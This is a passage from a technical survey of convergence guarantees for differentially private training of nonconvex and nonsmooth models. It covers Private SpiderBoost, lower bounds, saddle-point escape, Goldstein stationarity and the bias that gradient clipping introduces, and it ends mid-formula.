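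With L = β = B = 1, the bound on the gradient's length is √(8r). For n = 50,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 0.13 with a thousand parameters, and 233 steps are enough to reach it. With a million parameters it is 0.74, which is not much better than the trivial bound L = 1.

*DP-FedSOFIM* (2026), for example, applies this argument to a method that trains one model across many separate data holders and rescales updates by an estimate of the curvature. The result again has a term that shrinks as 1/T and a floor that more training cannot lower, and both clipping and the rescaling add to that floor.

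Mukherjee and Liu proved that DP-SGD's gradients approach zero as training continues. This is consistent with the existence of a floor because they fix the noise to give a certain ε for each update, not for the whole run, so the total privacy loss grows without limit as the number of steps does. If the total ε is fixed instead, longer runs require more noise per step, and there is still a floor.

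### Private SpiderBoost

Noisy gradient descent estimates every gradient from scratch, so each time it must add enough noise to mask one record's entire gradient, which can have length L. But on a β-smooth loss, one record's gradient changes by at most β times the distance the model has moved. An algorithm that already has a good estimate of the last gradient therefore only needs to estimate the change, which takes little noise to mask when the model has moved a short distance.

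Raman Arora and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea in *Faster Rates of Convergence to Stationary Points in Differentially Private Optimization*. Private SpiderBoost, named after the non-private method it adapts, works in phases of q steps:

1. At the start of each phase, average the gradients of a large batch and add noise scaled to L. This is the first gradient estimate.
2. At every other step, take a new batch and compute how much each record's gradient has changed since the previous parameters. Average the changes, add noise scaled to β times the distance just moved, and add the result to the current estimate.
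3. After each estimate, take a step of size η against it.
4. At the end, publish one of the parameter vectors from the path, chosen at random.

The noise in step 2 also has an upper limit, because a record's gradient can never change by more than 2L.

A full-batch calculation that ignores constants and takes η to be about 1/β shows where the improvement comes from. Over T steps, the algorithm computes T/q fresh gradients and about T gradient changes. When they share the privacy budget, the squared length of the noise is L²r²T/q for each fresh gradient and β²r²T times the squared distance moved for each change.

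The errors in the changes accumulate until the next fresh gradient. If the gradient estimates have typical length G, each step moves the model by G/β, so the squared error accumulated in a phase is about q · r²T · G². Setting q to a small multiple of 1/(r²T) keeps this well below G², so it stays small relative to the squared length of the gradient. The remaining squared error comes from the fresh gradient and is L²r²T/q, which is about L²r⁴T² for this q.

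The descent inequality contributes a second term, βB/T. The two are equal when T is about (βB/L²)^(1/3) · r^(−4/3), and the gradient then has a length of order

(LβB)^(1/3) · r^(2/3).

The full theorem adds a term of order Lr, which is usually smaller. With a thousand parameters and all the constants set to 1, the calculation gives about 3,600 steps in phases of 60. Full batches would require 180 million gradient evaluations. Arora and colleagues' random batches reduce this to about 7 million, or 136 passes over the data, ignoring logarithms.

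Private SpiderBoost needs smoothness for privacy as well as accuracy. Its noise in step 2 is large enough only if each record's gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. A ReLU network's gradient can jump, so a single record could change the estimate by far more than the noise would hide. DP-SGD avoids this problem by matching its noise to a clipping threshold, which holds for any loss. Private SpiderBoost could similarly clip each record's gradient change to β times the distance moved. This would restore the privacy guarantee but make the estimate less accurate whenever a jump occurred.

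### How short can a private gradient be?

Arora and colleagues also proved that every private algorithm must, on some data set, leave a gradient of length at least of order L · min(1, r). Their proof uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic near its minimum and linear further away, and constructs it so that the minimiser is the average of the records. The gradient has length L far from the average, but near the average its length is proportional to the distance from it. No private algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the average, by the fingerprinting lower bound. Because this loss is convex, the bound on the gradient applies to both convex and nonconvex problems.

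For convex losses, algorithms reach order r, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For nonconvex losses, Private SpiderBoost reaches r^(2/3). The two rates agree only when the loss is almost linear, with βB at most about L²r. *Improved Rates of Differentially Private Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2025) still cites the convex lower bound as the best known for nonconvex losses.

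An informal argument suggests that methods that learn only through noisy gradients cannot beat r^(2/3). If such a method makes Q queries in total, privacy requires an error of at least about Lr√Q in each gradient, and of about βr√Q per unit of distance in each change of gradient. Yossi Arjevani and colleagues proved, for non-private optimisation, that Q queries with errors τ₁ and τ₂ of these two kinds leave a gradient of at least about (Bτ₁τ₂/Q)^(1/3). When the two errors are substituted, Q cancels and the bound becomes (LβB)^(1/3) · r^(2/3), which is the rate of Private SpiderBoost. More queries do not help, because each one becomes noisier. In the convex case, algorithms can avoid noisy gradients by training without noise and perturbing the result, but the privacy proof for that approach needs the nonexpansive steps that convexity provides.

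### Warm starts

The exponential mechanism does not use gradients, so this argument does not apply to it. Lowy and colleagues combined it with Private SpiderBoost. They used half the privacy budget to choose a starting point with the exponential mechanism and the other half to run Private SpiderBoost from there.

The exponential mechanism helps by reducing B, the excess loss at the start, to about LD · d/(nε), which is about LD√d · r if we ignore logarithms. Substituting this into (LβB)^(1/3) · r^(2/3) gives a gradient of order r · d^(1/6). This is smaller than r^(2/3) when d is below nε, and it matches the lower bound when d is a constant. The combined method's running time includes that of the exponential mechanism.

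The table compares the rates for n = 50,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with every constant and logarithmic factor outside r set to 1. The rows for population risk describe gradients averaged over new records instead of the training records.

| Result | Rate | d = 1,000 (r = 0.0021) | d = 1,000,000 (r = 0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient descent | r^(1/2) | 0.046 | 0.26 |
| Private SpiderBoost | r^(2/3) | 0.017 | 0.17 |
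| Warm start, exponential time | r · d^(1/6) | 0.0068 | 0.7 |
| Lower bound | r | 0.0021 | 0.07 |
| Population risk, one pass | n^(−1/3) + r^(1/2) | 0.073 | 0.29 |
| Population risk, lower bound | n^(−1/2) + r | 0.0066 | 0.07 |

Setting the constants to 1 makes the warm start look better than it is. With a thousand parameters and half the privacy budget, the bound on the exponential mechanism guarantees only B ≤ 0.67LD, while any starting point has B ≤ LD. The gradient bound scales with the cube root of B, so this multiplies it by 0.87, a small improvement. Halving the budget for the second stage doubles r, which multiplies the gradient bound by 1.6. At this data size, the warm start therefore worsens the proven bound, and it improves the bound only with much more data.

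In 2024, Lowy and colleagues also tested a practical version that replaces the exponential mechanism with DP-SGD. On a synthetic nonconvex problem with a hundred records and a hundred parameters, it reached points with smaller gradients than either algorithm alone when ε was 1 or less, but made little difference at ε = 2 and ε = 4. They believe that order r is achievable for all smooth nonconvex losses, but not by changing the first stage of their method, because the exponential mechanism is already optimal there.

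Lowy and Liu (2025), in *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization*, still described the optimal nonconvex rate as unknown. A February 2026 table of published rates in Xu, Tao and colleagues' *Finding Differentially Private Second Order Stationary Points in Stochastic Minimax Optimization* lists r^(2/3) as the best for empirical risk, excluding warm starts. The gap between 0.17 and 0.07 in the last column was therefore still unexplained at that date.

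### Gradients on new records

A gradient that is small on the training data may not be small on the population. For convex losses, uniform stability was used to compare the loss on training records with the loss on new ones. That argument relies on the empirical risk being an average of per-record losses. It does not apply to the length of the average gradient, which is not an average of per-record lengths. The difference between the training and population gradients can be bounded for all θ at once, but for general losses the bound is of order √(d/n). With n = 50,000, this is about 0.14 for a thousand parameters, but too large to be useful for a million.

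Arora and colleagues instead process each record only once, so that every gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. This leaves so few records per step that a long chain of noisy changes would accumulate too much error, so they arrange the steps of each round in a binary tree. In a round of eight steps, the estimate at the eighth step is the starting estimate plus three changes, one for each level of the tree, compared with seven in Private SpiderBoost. In general, each estimate in a round of 2^k steps needs at most k changes.

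The resulting rate is n^(−1/3) + r^(1/2), using only n gradient evaluations. The n^(−1/3) term is not due to privacy, since Arjevani and colleagues showed that non-private methods cannot improve on it in very high dimensions given n noisy gradients. For convex losses, the corresponding term is n^(−1/2). To Liu and Talwar's knowledge, whether low-dimensional nonconvex problems allow something better than n^(−1/3) was still an open question in early 2025 (*Adaptive Batch Size for Privately Finding Second-Order Stationary Points*, 2024).

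### Saddle points

The gradient is zero at every smooth local minimum, but also at local maxima and *saddle points*, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Removing the ReLU from the two-weight network in the first section gives the loss ½(uv − 1)², which has a saddle point at u = v = 0. The gradient there is zero and the loss is ½. Increasing both weights slightly lowers the loss, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it.

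Gradient descent stays at this saddle if it starts exactly there, but it leaves if it starts slightly to the side, because each step multiplies its displacement in the downhill direction by about 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a displacement of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about 49 steps. Random noise supplies the initial displacement, and non-private optimisers add noise on purpose.

To exclude saddles, theorists use a stricter target. A point is *α-second-order stationary* if the gradient there has length at most α and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(ρα). The Hessian's eigenvalues measure the curvature in different directions, and ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change as θ moves. The saddle above has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it is not α-second-order stationary when ρα is below 1.

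The square root makes the two conditions equally demanding. If the curvature in some direction is −√(ρα), it stays negative for a distance of about √(α/ρ), and moving that far lowers the loss by about α^(3/2)/√ρ. In Liu and Talwar's analysis, escaping takes about β/√(ρα) steps, so the loss falls by about α²/β per step, as much as in an ordinary gradient step where the gradient has length α.

DP-SGD already adds noise, so it might escape saddles without modification. In *Noise is All You Need*, Avdiukhin, Dinitz and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this claim with α of order r^(1/2), the same rate as for ordinary stationary points. Privacy requires far more noise than escaping a saddle does, so they had to prove that the noise does not undo the progress made by the gradients.

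Their algorithm is noisy stochastic gradient descent without clipping. They assume a smooth loss, a Lipschitz Hessian and per-record gradients that are tightly concentrated around their average, but no fixed Lipschitz constant for the loss. Under these assumptions, the gradient norms along the whole path stay below a computable threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, clipping at that threshold would change nothing, so the usual privacy proof applies. The small chance of a larger gradient raises δ to 2δ. Unlike the guarantee with clipping, which holds for any data, this one depends on the data satisfying the assumptions.

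More elaborate algorithms have better rates. For empirical risk, Ganesh and colleagues reached r^(2/3) in 2023, which matches the rate of Private SpiderBoost while also avoiding saddles. For population risk, they announced n^(−1/3) + r^(3/7), but Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Second-Order Convergence in Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization*, found an error in the proof. The analysis of how the algorithm escapes saddles treated the gradients as exact and used a step size that is safe only for exact gradients, although the algorithm estimates them from random batches. Repairing the proof directly would weaken the guarantee, allowing negative curvature of order α^(2/5) instead of α^(1/2) at the final point.

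Tao and colleagues designed a new algorithm that meets the original definition at a rate of n^(−1/3) + r^(2/5). At r = 0.07, the privacy term is 0.35 rather than the announced 0.32. Lowy and colleagues' warm-start result for population risk relied on the announced rate, so it needs correcting too.

In a revision dated February 2025, Liu and Talwar fixed the error differently and reached n^(−1/3) + r^(1/2), which lowers the privacy term to 0.26 and matches the rate for ordinary stationary points. They made two main changes:

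- The number of records in each batch is proportional to the distance the model has just moved. One record's influence on the estimated change is proportional to that distance divided by the batch size, so it stays constant. The earlier algorithm used a fixed batch size and had to add enough noise for the longest permitted step, even when the actual step was short.
- Near a possible saddle, the algorithm estimates the Hessian as well as the gradient. Repeatedly moving along the estimated slope magnifies the component with the most negative curvature, which leads the model away from the saddle.

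Their algorithm returns a list of parameter vectors, at least one of which is second-order stationary, and identifying that one takes a further private computation. Tao and colleagues avoid this extra step by measuring how far the model moves after receiving noise at a suspected saddle. If the model stays nearby, the algorithm treats the point as not being a saddle and returns that point. Xu and colleagues use a similar test in an algorithm that needs only gradients. Their algorithm is designed for problems in which one set of parameters minimises a loss while another maximises it, and ordinary training is a special case. Its rates are r^(2/3) for empirical risk and n^(−1/3) + r^(1/2) for population risk, the same as Arora and colleagues' rates for ordinary stationary points.

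### What a short gradient leaves open

If the loss is convex, the tangent condition implies that a point θ with a gradient of length α has an excess risk of at most αD. Without convexity, a short gradient does not bound the excess risk, even if the point also meets the second-order condition. For example, adding a third weight to the small network gives the loss ½(uvw − 1)². At u = v = w = 0, the gradient and the entire Hessian are zero, so the point is second-order stationary for every α. Yet its loss is ½, and it is not a local minimum, because increasing all three weights together lowers the loss until it reaches zero when each weight is 1.

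The theorem for noisy gradient descent does not guarantee that training improves the model. At the value of ηT that minimises the bound on the gradient, the noise terms in the descent inequality add up to B, the gap between the starting loss and the minimum. The proof therefore shows only that the final loss is at most B above the starting loss. Less training would tighten this limit but weaken the bound on the gradient.

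The length of the gradient also depends on which weights the network uses to produce the same output. With the loss ½(uv − 1)², the weights (u, v) = (0.71, 0.71) and (0.1, 5) both give an output uv of about 0.5 and a loss of about 0.125, but the gradient has length 0.5 at the first pair and 2.5 at the second. An algorithm could therefore make the gradient five times shorter by moving from the second pair to the first, while the output stays at about 0.5.

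The population rates share these weaknesses because they describe the slope of the expected loss, not its value or the share of correct answers. For example, a ReLU network with several layers and no constant terms has zero gradient when all its weights are zero, because each weight's effect on the output is multiplied by other weights that are zero. This is true on both training data and new data (taking the ReLU's slope at its kink to be zero, as most software does). The network gives the same output for every input, so with two equally common classes its test accuracy is 50%.

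## What happens when the gradient jumps, as in ReLU networks?

The previous section's guarantees of a small gradient all assume a smooth loss. A ReLU network's loss is not smooth, so theorists have had to find targets that an algorithm can reach even when the gradient jumps.

With v fixed at 1, the two-weight network with loss ½(v · max(0, u) − 1)² has slope 0 in u when u is negative, because the unit outputs zero. When u is positive, the slope is u − 1, which is close to −1 for small u. The slope jumps from 0 to −1 at u = 0, so no finite β can limit its change to β times the distance moved. A larger network has such a jump for every hidden unit and every record, wherever the weights make that unit's input zero.

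### Why a short gradient is the wrong target

The simplest loss with a kink is |x|. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so even a nearly perfect model would fail any test that requires a gradient shorter than 1.

At a kink, theorists use the *Clarke subdifferential*, which contains the limits of the gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. For |x| at 0, it contains every number from −1 to 1. Because that includes zero, x = 0 counts as a stationary point, but an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing exactly there.

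For |x|, we could ask the algorithm to come close to such a point, but this is too hard in general. *On the Complexity of Deterministic Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Optimization* (Jordan, Lin and Zampetakis, 2022) describes two earlier negative results. No algorithm can always find a point with a small Clarke subgradient in finitely many queries, because two functions can give the same answers to every query but have no such point in common. Even getting near one can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of parameters d.

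### Weak convexity

One approach is to allow only some kinds of kink. *Step-Size Stability in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which a loss f is *w-weakly convex* if f(θ) + (w/2)‖θ‖² is convex. Such a loss can fall below its tangent at θ, but by at most (w/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² at any other point θ′. Every β-smooth loss is β-weakly convex, and the nonsmooth loss |x| is weakly convex with w = 0.

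The Moreau envelope, used earlier to smooth convex kinks, also works here. For β above w, the function f(v) + (β/2)‖θ − v‖² is strongly convex in v, so it has a unique minimiser v̂. The envelope's gradient at θ is β(θ − v̂), which is also a subgradient of f at v̂. If its length is at most α, then θ lies within α/β of v̂, where f has a subgradient of length at most α. For f(x) = |x| and β = 1, the envelope's gradient at x = 0.01 is 0.01, and v̂ is the minimum of f, at x = 0.

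Bassily, Guzmán and Menart (2021), in *Differentially Private Stochastic Optimization*, gave the first private algorithm for weakly convex losses with kinks. The algorithm repeatedly moves from θ to an approximation of v̂. An exact move lowers the loss by at least (β/2)‖θ − v̂‖², which equals the squared norm of the envelope's gradient, divided by 2β. This bound replaces the descent inequality and doesn't require smoothness. Finding v̂ is a strongly convex problem, so a private method for convex losses can solve it approximately.

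On new records, the envelope's gradient then has length of order n^(−1/4) + r^(1/3), where r = √(d log(1/δ))/(nε) as before. For 50,000 records with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 0.20 with a thousand parameters and 0.47 with a million, ignoring constants. For the ordinary gradient of a smooth loss, the lengths were 0.073 and 0.29. With a thousand parameters, the algorithm needs about n^1.5 gradients, or 11 million.

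ReLU networks are not weakly convex in general. In the small network with v = 1, the loss at u = 0 is ½, but the average of the losses at u = h and u = −h is ½ − h/2 + h²/4. This is lower than ½ for small h, so the loss is not convex. Adding (w/2)u² can make it convex only if w is at least 1/h − ½, which is 999.5 for h = 0.001. This bound grows without limit as h shrinks, so no finite w is enough.

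With v = −1, the slope jumps up from 0 to 1 instead, which weak convexity permits. Weak convexity forbids kinks where switching on an idle unit would lower the loss, so the theorem excludes those points.

### Goldstein stationarity

In 1977, Allen Goldstein proposed a condition that works for both kinds of kink. A point θ is *(R, α)-Goldstein stationary* if some weighted average of the gradients at points within distance R of θ has length at most α.

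For |x| with R = 0.1 and x = 0.03, the interval from −0.07 to 0.13 contains gradients of both −1 and 1, and their equally weighted average is 0. Every x within 0.1 of the minimum passes for the same reason. Beyond that distance, the gradients in the interval are all −1 or all 1, so x fails for every α below 1. The points that pass now form an interval instead of a single point, so a noisy algorithm can reach one.

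If the loss is β-smooth, gradients at points within distance R of θ differ from the gradient at θ by at most βR. So if θ is an (R, α)-Goldstein stationary point, the gradient at θ has norm at most α + βR.

For a ReLU network, the condition can be very weak, because a point can satisfy it just by being close to a flat region. At (u, v) = (0.1, 1), the small network's gradient has length 0.9, and gradient descent from there would reduce the loss from 0.405 to zero. But at (−0.05, 1), which is 0.15 away, the unit is off and the gradient is zero. With R = 0.2, (0.1, 1) is therefore Goldstein stationary for every α.

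### Descent without smoothness

When a loss has kinks, the gradient at θ may not predict how a step Δ will change the loss. An algorithm can instead use the gradient at a uniformly random point on the segment from θ to θ + Δ. The inner product of that gradient with Δ is an unbiased estimate of the change in the loss, because the change equals the average of ⟨∇F, Δ⟩ along the segment. Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona built an algorithm on this identity in 2023, and private versions followed.

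The algorithm works in blocks of M steps, each no longer than R/M, so all the gradients in a block come from within R of the block's average position. If the average of these gradients is longer than α, then M steps of length R/M in the opposite direction would have lowered the loss by more than Rα, as estimated from the same gradients. That direction depends on gradients not yet computed when the block starts, so the algorithm adjusts its step after each gradient. The resulting decrease in loss falls short of what the best fixed step would achieve by at most about 1.5LR/√M, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

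If M is a few times (L/α)², the shortfall is less than Rα, and the block lowers the loss by on the order of Rα. If the starting loss exceeds the minimum by B, at most about B/(Rα) blocks can do this. The algorithm therefore reaches a Goldstein stationary point after about BL²/(Rα³) steps.

### Private gradients from loss values

A private version must also limit how much one record can change each gradient estimate. This is easier when the gradient changes only slightly between nearby points, as Private SpiderBoost requires. *Randomised smoothing* provides this property by replacing the loss with its average over a ball of radius R. For |x|, the smoothed loss has slope x/R between −R and R, so the slope no longer jumps at 0.

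Suppose an L-Lipschitz loss in d dimensions is smoothed by averaging it over a ball of radius R around each point. The smoothed loss differs from the original by at most LR, and its smoothness constant is of order L√d/R. Its gradient is the average of the original gradients within the ball, so a point where this gradient is small is Goldstein stationary for the original loss.

Loss values alone are enough to estimate the smoothed gradient:

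1. Draw a random direction y of length 1.
2. Evaluate the loss at θ + Ry and θ − Ry.
3. Multiply the difference by d/(2R), and then by y.

For |x| at x = 0.05 with R = 0.1, the values at x + R and x − R are 0.15 and 0.05. Their difference divided by 0.2 is 0.5, which is x/R. In higher dimensions, each direction gives only one component of the gradient, so the estimate is multiplied by d to compensate for the others. A single estimate can therefore have norm as large as dL, although the true gradient's norm never exceeds L.

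Zhang, Tran and Cutkosky (2024), in *Private Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, used these estimates in the first private algorithm for Lipschitz losses with arbitrary kinks. For each record, the algorithm averages estimates along d random directions. The noise is set for the worst case, in which swapping one record in a batch of b changes the estimate by 2dL/b, so it is d times larger than true gradients would require. As in Private SpiderBoost, the algorithm mostly estimates changes in the gradient, and it uses a binary tree to keep the noise in the sum of these changes low.

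Kornowski, Liu and Talwar (2024), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Private Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, noticed that the worst case is extremely unlikely if each record has enough random directions. The average over a record's directions is then very close to its smoothed gradient, whose norm is at most L, so the sensitivity falls from order dL/b to order L/b. The small probability that the average is not this close becomes part of δ. They also designed an algorithm that passes over the data many times.

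The table gives the number of records each algorithm needs, without constants or logarithms and with L = B = 1. The examples use R = α = 0.1 and ε = 1.

| Algorithm | Records needed | d = 1,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, worst-case sensitivity | d/(Rα³) + d^(3/2)/(εRα²) | 42 million | 1 trillion |
| One pass, reduced sensitivity | √d/(Rα³) + d/(εRα²) | 1.3 million | 1 billion |
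| Many passes, new records | d/α² + d^(3/4)/(εR^(1/2)α^(3/2)) | 118,000 | 103 million |
| Many passes, training records only | d^(3/4)/(εR^(1/2)α^(3/2)) | 18,000 | 3.2 million |

The reduced sensitivity also lowers the first term, which is unrelated to privacy. Zhang and colleagues had thought this term had to grow linearly with d. *Dimension-Free Decentralized Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2026) gives d/(Rα³) as the optimal number of loss evaluations without privacy, but Kornowski and colleagues pointed out that one record can supply many evaluations, so the number of records can be smaller. This takes more computing time, because each record may need more than d² evaluations. A version that averages gradients at random nearby points, instead of loss values, needs about d² times fewer evaluations for the same number of records.

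Replacing β with L√d/R in Private SpiderBoost's rate, (LβB)^(1/3) · r^(2/3), gives the last row of the table, so the extra dependence on d comes from the smoothing. Lasry–Lions smoothing, which applies the Moreau envelope twice, avoids the factor √d. Kornowski and colleagues used it to reduce the number of training records required to about 2,200 for a thousand parameters, but their algorithm takes exponential time and reaches a weaker form of Goldstein stationarity. According to Jordan and colleagues, no efficient smoothing method can avoid a dependence on dimension for all Lipschitz losses.

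The d/α² term in the third row comes from bounding the difference between training and population gradients at all θ at once. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with a stability argument whose bound does not contain d. Its theorem covers a nonprivate algorithm, but a private counterpart could remove the need for most of the 103 million records in the last column.

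All these results assume an L-Lipschitz loss, which a ReLU network has only on a bounded set. The many-pass algorithm moves at most about B/α from its starting point, so a Lipschitz bound within roughly that distance is enough. With B = 1 and α = 0.1, that distance is 10, and the two-weight network's gradients within 10 of the origin can have norms as large as 490. For the training data, the number of records the algorithm needs grows in proportion to L. The additional d/α² term for new records grows as L².

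### The limit on speed

Essentially no gradient-based method, randomised or not, can improve on the BL²/(Rα³) steps derived above by more than a constant factor, even if every gradient is exact. Kornowski (2026) proved this in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*. The best earlier lower bound was of order 1/α². With R = α = 0.1 and L = B = 1, the new bound is about 10,000 gradients, ignoring constants, whereas a smooth loss with exact gradients needs about 100.

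The hard function in the proof has about 1/(Rα) blocks of about 1/α² coordinates each. Each query reveals at most one new coordinate in a block, and a block stays hidden until the algorithm has explored much of the previous block. Until the algorithm reaches the last block, every average of nearby gradients has norm greater than α.

The bound is on the number of queries an algorithm makes when privacy is not required, so it does not limit what an algorithm can learn from a given number of records. Kornowski names only the two 2024 papers above as work on private Goldstein stationarity, and both leave matching lower bounds on the number of records as an open problem.

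Algorithms that make no random choices are far slower. Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, proved that such algorithms need a number of queries exponential in d when α is below L/3. With L = 1, α = 1/8 and d = 100 parameters, the lower bound is about 10²⁶ queries. It does not apply to private algorithms because they have to be random.

### Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation

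In practice, one can also replace ReLU with a smooth activation, which removes the kink inside each unit, where the problem has only one dimension. For example, the softplus function ln(1 + e^(ku))/k differs from ReLU by at most 0.69/k, and its slope changes at a rate of at most k/4. With k = 10, these bounds are 0.069 and 2.5.

Smoothing in one dimension also takes much less computation. For convex linear models such as support vector machines, Bassily and colleagues applied the Moreau envelope to the one-dimensional function that turns ⟨θ, x⟩ into a loss. Computing each gradient then requires a short bisection search instead of a d-dimensional minimisation. The resulting algorithm reaches the optimal population rate in about n log n steps, while the 2019 method needs n^4.5 gradients.

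In 2020, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed using bounded activations in private training to keep gradients short, so that clipping would remove less of them. These activations, called tempered sigmoids, include tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. In the two-weight network at (10, 10), the gradient has length 1,400 with ReLU and 9 with tanh.

Using tanh also makes the loss smooth on any bounded set of weights. This restores the descent inequality and the rates that follow from it, and Private SpiderBoost again adds enough noise for privacy. The last-iterate privacy bounds for smooth nonconvex losses apply too. If the loss on the network's output has a kink, as the hinge loss does, the loss as a function of the weights is still weakly convex on a bounded set, so the 2021 algorithm applies.

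The constants can still be large. In the two-weight network with tanh, the curvature in u at u = 0 is v², so β is at least 100 on any set that includes the point u = 0, v = 10. The last-iterate bound improves on the crude limit only while ηβ is below about 0.41, so the step size η would have to be below about 0.0041.

Smooth activations do not make the loss convex. With tanh, the two-weight network has the same saddle point at (0, 0) as it does without an activation. Gradient steps can therefore still move two models further apart, and a small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss.

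## What does clipping do when gradients have no known bound?

Most of the accuracy theorems so far assume an L-Lipschitz loss. If the clipping threshold C is at least L, no gradient exceeds it, so clipping has no effect and the proofs can leave it out. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) explains that for a neural network, L would have to bound the gradient for every possible record and parameter vector, so it is usually unknown and may be impossible to compute. Even if L were known, noise scaled to it could be much larger than a typical gradient.

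In practice people choose a much lower threshold, so clipping changes many gradients. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Automatic Clipping* that clipping shortened every gradient at every step when they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to generate text. On text classification tasks it shortened about 20% to 60% of them. For an image classifier trained privately on ImageNet, doubling the threshold could lower accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it could lower accuracy to 0.1%.

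### How clipping can reverse a step

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and at θ = 0 three records have gradients 3, −1 and −1. Their mean is 1/3, so gradient descent lowers θ. Clipping at C = 1 shrinks the first gradient to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The mean is now −1/3, so the step raises θ. Larger batches don't help, because the error is in the mean of the clipped gradients.

These gradients could come from the losses ½(θ + 3)², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 1)², whose average is lowest at θ = −1/3. Clipped training with C = 1 settles at θ = ½, where the clipped gradients 1, −½ and −½ sum to zero. The table shows the effect of other thresholds.

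| Threshold C | Where training settles | True gradient there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 8/3 or more | −1/3 | 0 |

As the clipping threshold C falls, the settling point moves from the mean of the three targets (−3, 1 and 1) to their median. Lowering C reduces privacy noise but increases bias. Records with long gradients lose the most influence. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) cites experiments from 2019 in which underrepresented classes had longer gradients.

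Clipping can also stop training. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two records have the losses ½(θ + 3)² and ½(θ − 3)², and the clipping threshold C is 1. For any θ between −2 and 2, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1, which cancel. At θ = 2, for example, the average step is zero even though the true gradient is 2.

### Does clipped training minimise any loss?

With one parameter and convex losses, clipped training still minimises a convex function. For example, capping the slope of ½(θ + 3)² at 1 gives the slope of a Huber loss.

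With two parameters, the clipped gradients of a convex loss may not be the gradient of any function. For example, suppose a single record has the convex loss ½u² + v², whose gradient is (u, 2v). Where this gradient is longer than C = 1, clipping turns it into (u, 2v)/√(u² + 4v²). If that were the gradient of some function, the derivative of its first component with respect to v would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to u, because both would be the same mixed second derivative of the function. At (1, 1) they are −0.36 and −0.18, so no such function exists and the convex accuracy proof has no loss to apply to.

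Generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, are an exception. Each record's loss depends on θ only through ⟨θ, x⟩, so its gradient always lies along x. Clipping therefore caps the magnitude of a one-dimensional function's slope at C/‖x‖. If the function is convex, its slope never decreases, even after capping, so the capped function is also convex. For the logistic loss with ‖x‖ = 1 and C = ½, the capped loss keeps its original slope where the model classifies the record correctly and has a constant slope of magnitude ½ elsewhere.

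Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020) proved in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* that for convex models of this kind, private gradient descent with any threshold approaches the minimum of the capped loss, with error proportional to C/(nε). But the model that minimizes the capped loss can perform poorly under the original loss, and they found that a low threshold can leave an excess risk that does not shrink as n grows.

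### Symmetric gradient noise

The descent inequality applies to clipped steps whenever the loss is smooth, even if it is nonconvex. Each step lowers the loss by about η times the inner product of the true gradient and the average clipped gradient, minus a term of order η²C². Without clipping, this inner product is the squared length of the true gradient, but clipping can make it negative, as it does for the per-example gradients 3, −1 and −1.

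Chen and colleagues showed that the average clipped gradient cannot point away from the mean gradient g if the gradient noise is symmetric. The noise z is the difference between one record's gradient and g, and it is symmetric if z and −z are equally likely. If g − z points away from g, then g + z is at least as long and points more strongly towards g than g − z points away. Clipping never makes the longer vector shorter than the other, so the two clipped gradients cannot sum to a vector that points away from g.

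But the pair can cancel, so the guaranteed progress is multiplied by the probability that the noise is shorter than C/4. In the example that stalled, the noise is always 3 or −3, so this probability is zero and the theorem guarantees no progress.

With privacy noise and perfectly symmetric gradient noise, the bound on the squared gradient is of order C · r√(βB), divided by that probability, once the gradient is shorter than ¾C. This is the earlier rate for noisy gradient descent with C in place of L, and it needs no Lipschitz assumption. If the gradient noise is not symmetric, the bound has an extra term that measures how far it is from a symmetric distribution. Symmetry is sufficient but not necessary, because the average clipped step also points in the right direction when the gradient noise is skewed towards the true gradient.

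To check for symmetry, Chen and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and projected the per-record gradients onto random planes. The projections were lopsided before training and became more symmetric during training. Two-dimensional plots cannot establish symmetry in a space with many dimensions, and other networks may behave differently. Chen and colleagues note that recurrent language models in earlier work performed best with a clipping threshold of about 10, compared with about 1 for the convolutional networks, which may mean that the language models' gradients were less symmetric.

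They also proposed adding Gaussian noise to each record's gradient before clipping, which makes the distribution more symmetric. Noise with standard deviation k per coordinate reduces the bias to order ω²/k², where ω² is the variance of the per-record gradients (their average squared distance from the mean gradient). The guaranteed progress depends on the chance that the noise is shorter than C/4. With d parameters, the noise has a typical length of k√d. If C = 1 and the model has a million parameters, k must be below about 0.00025 for the typical length to be under C/4, and the bias bound is not useful when k is that small. They tested this method on problems with at most ten parameters.

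### Bounded variance

Koloskova and colleagues dropped the symmetry assumption and required only a smooth loss and a finite ω². They proved that clipped training reaches a gradient of length of order

min(ω, ω²/C),

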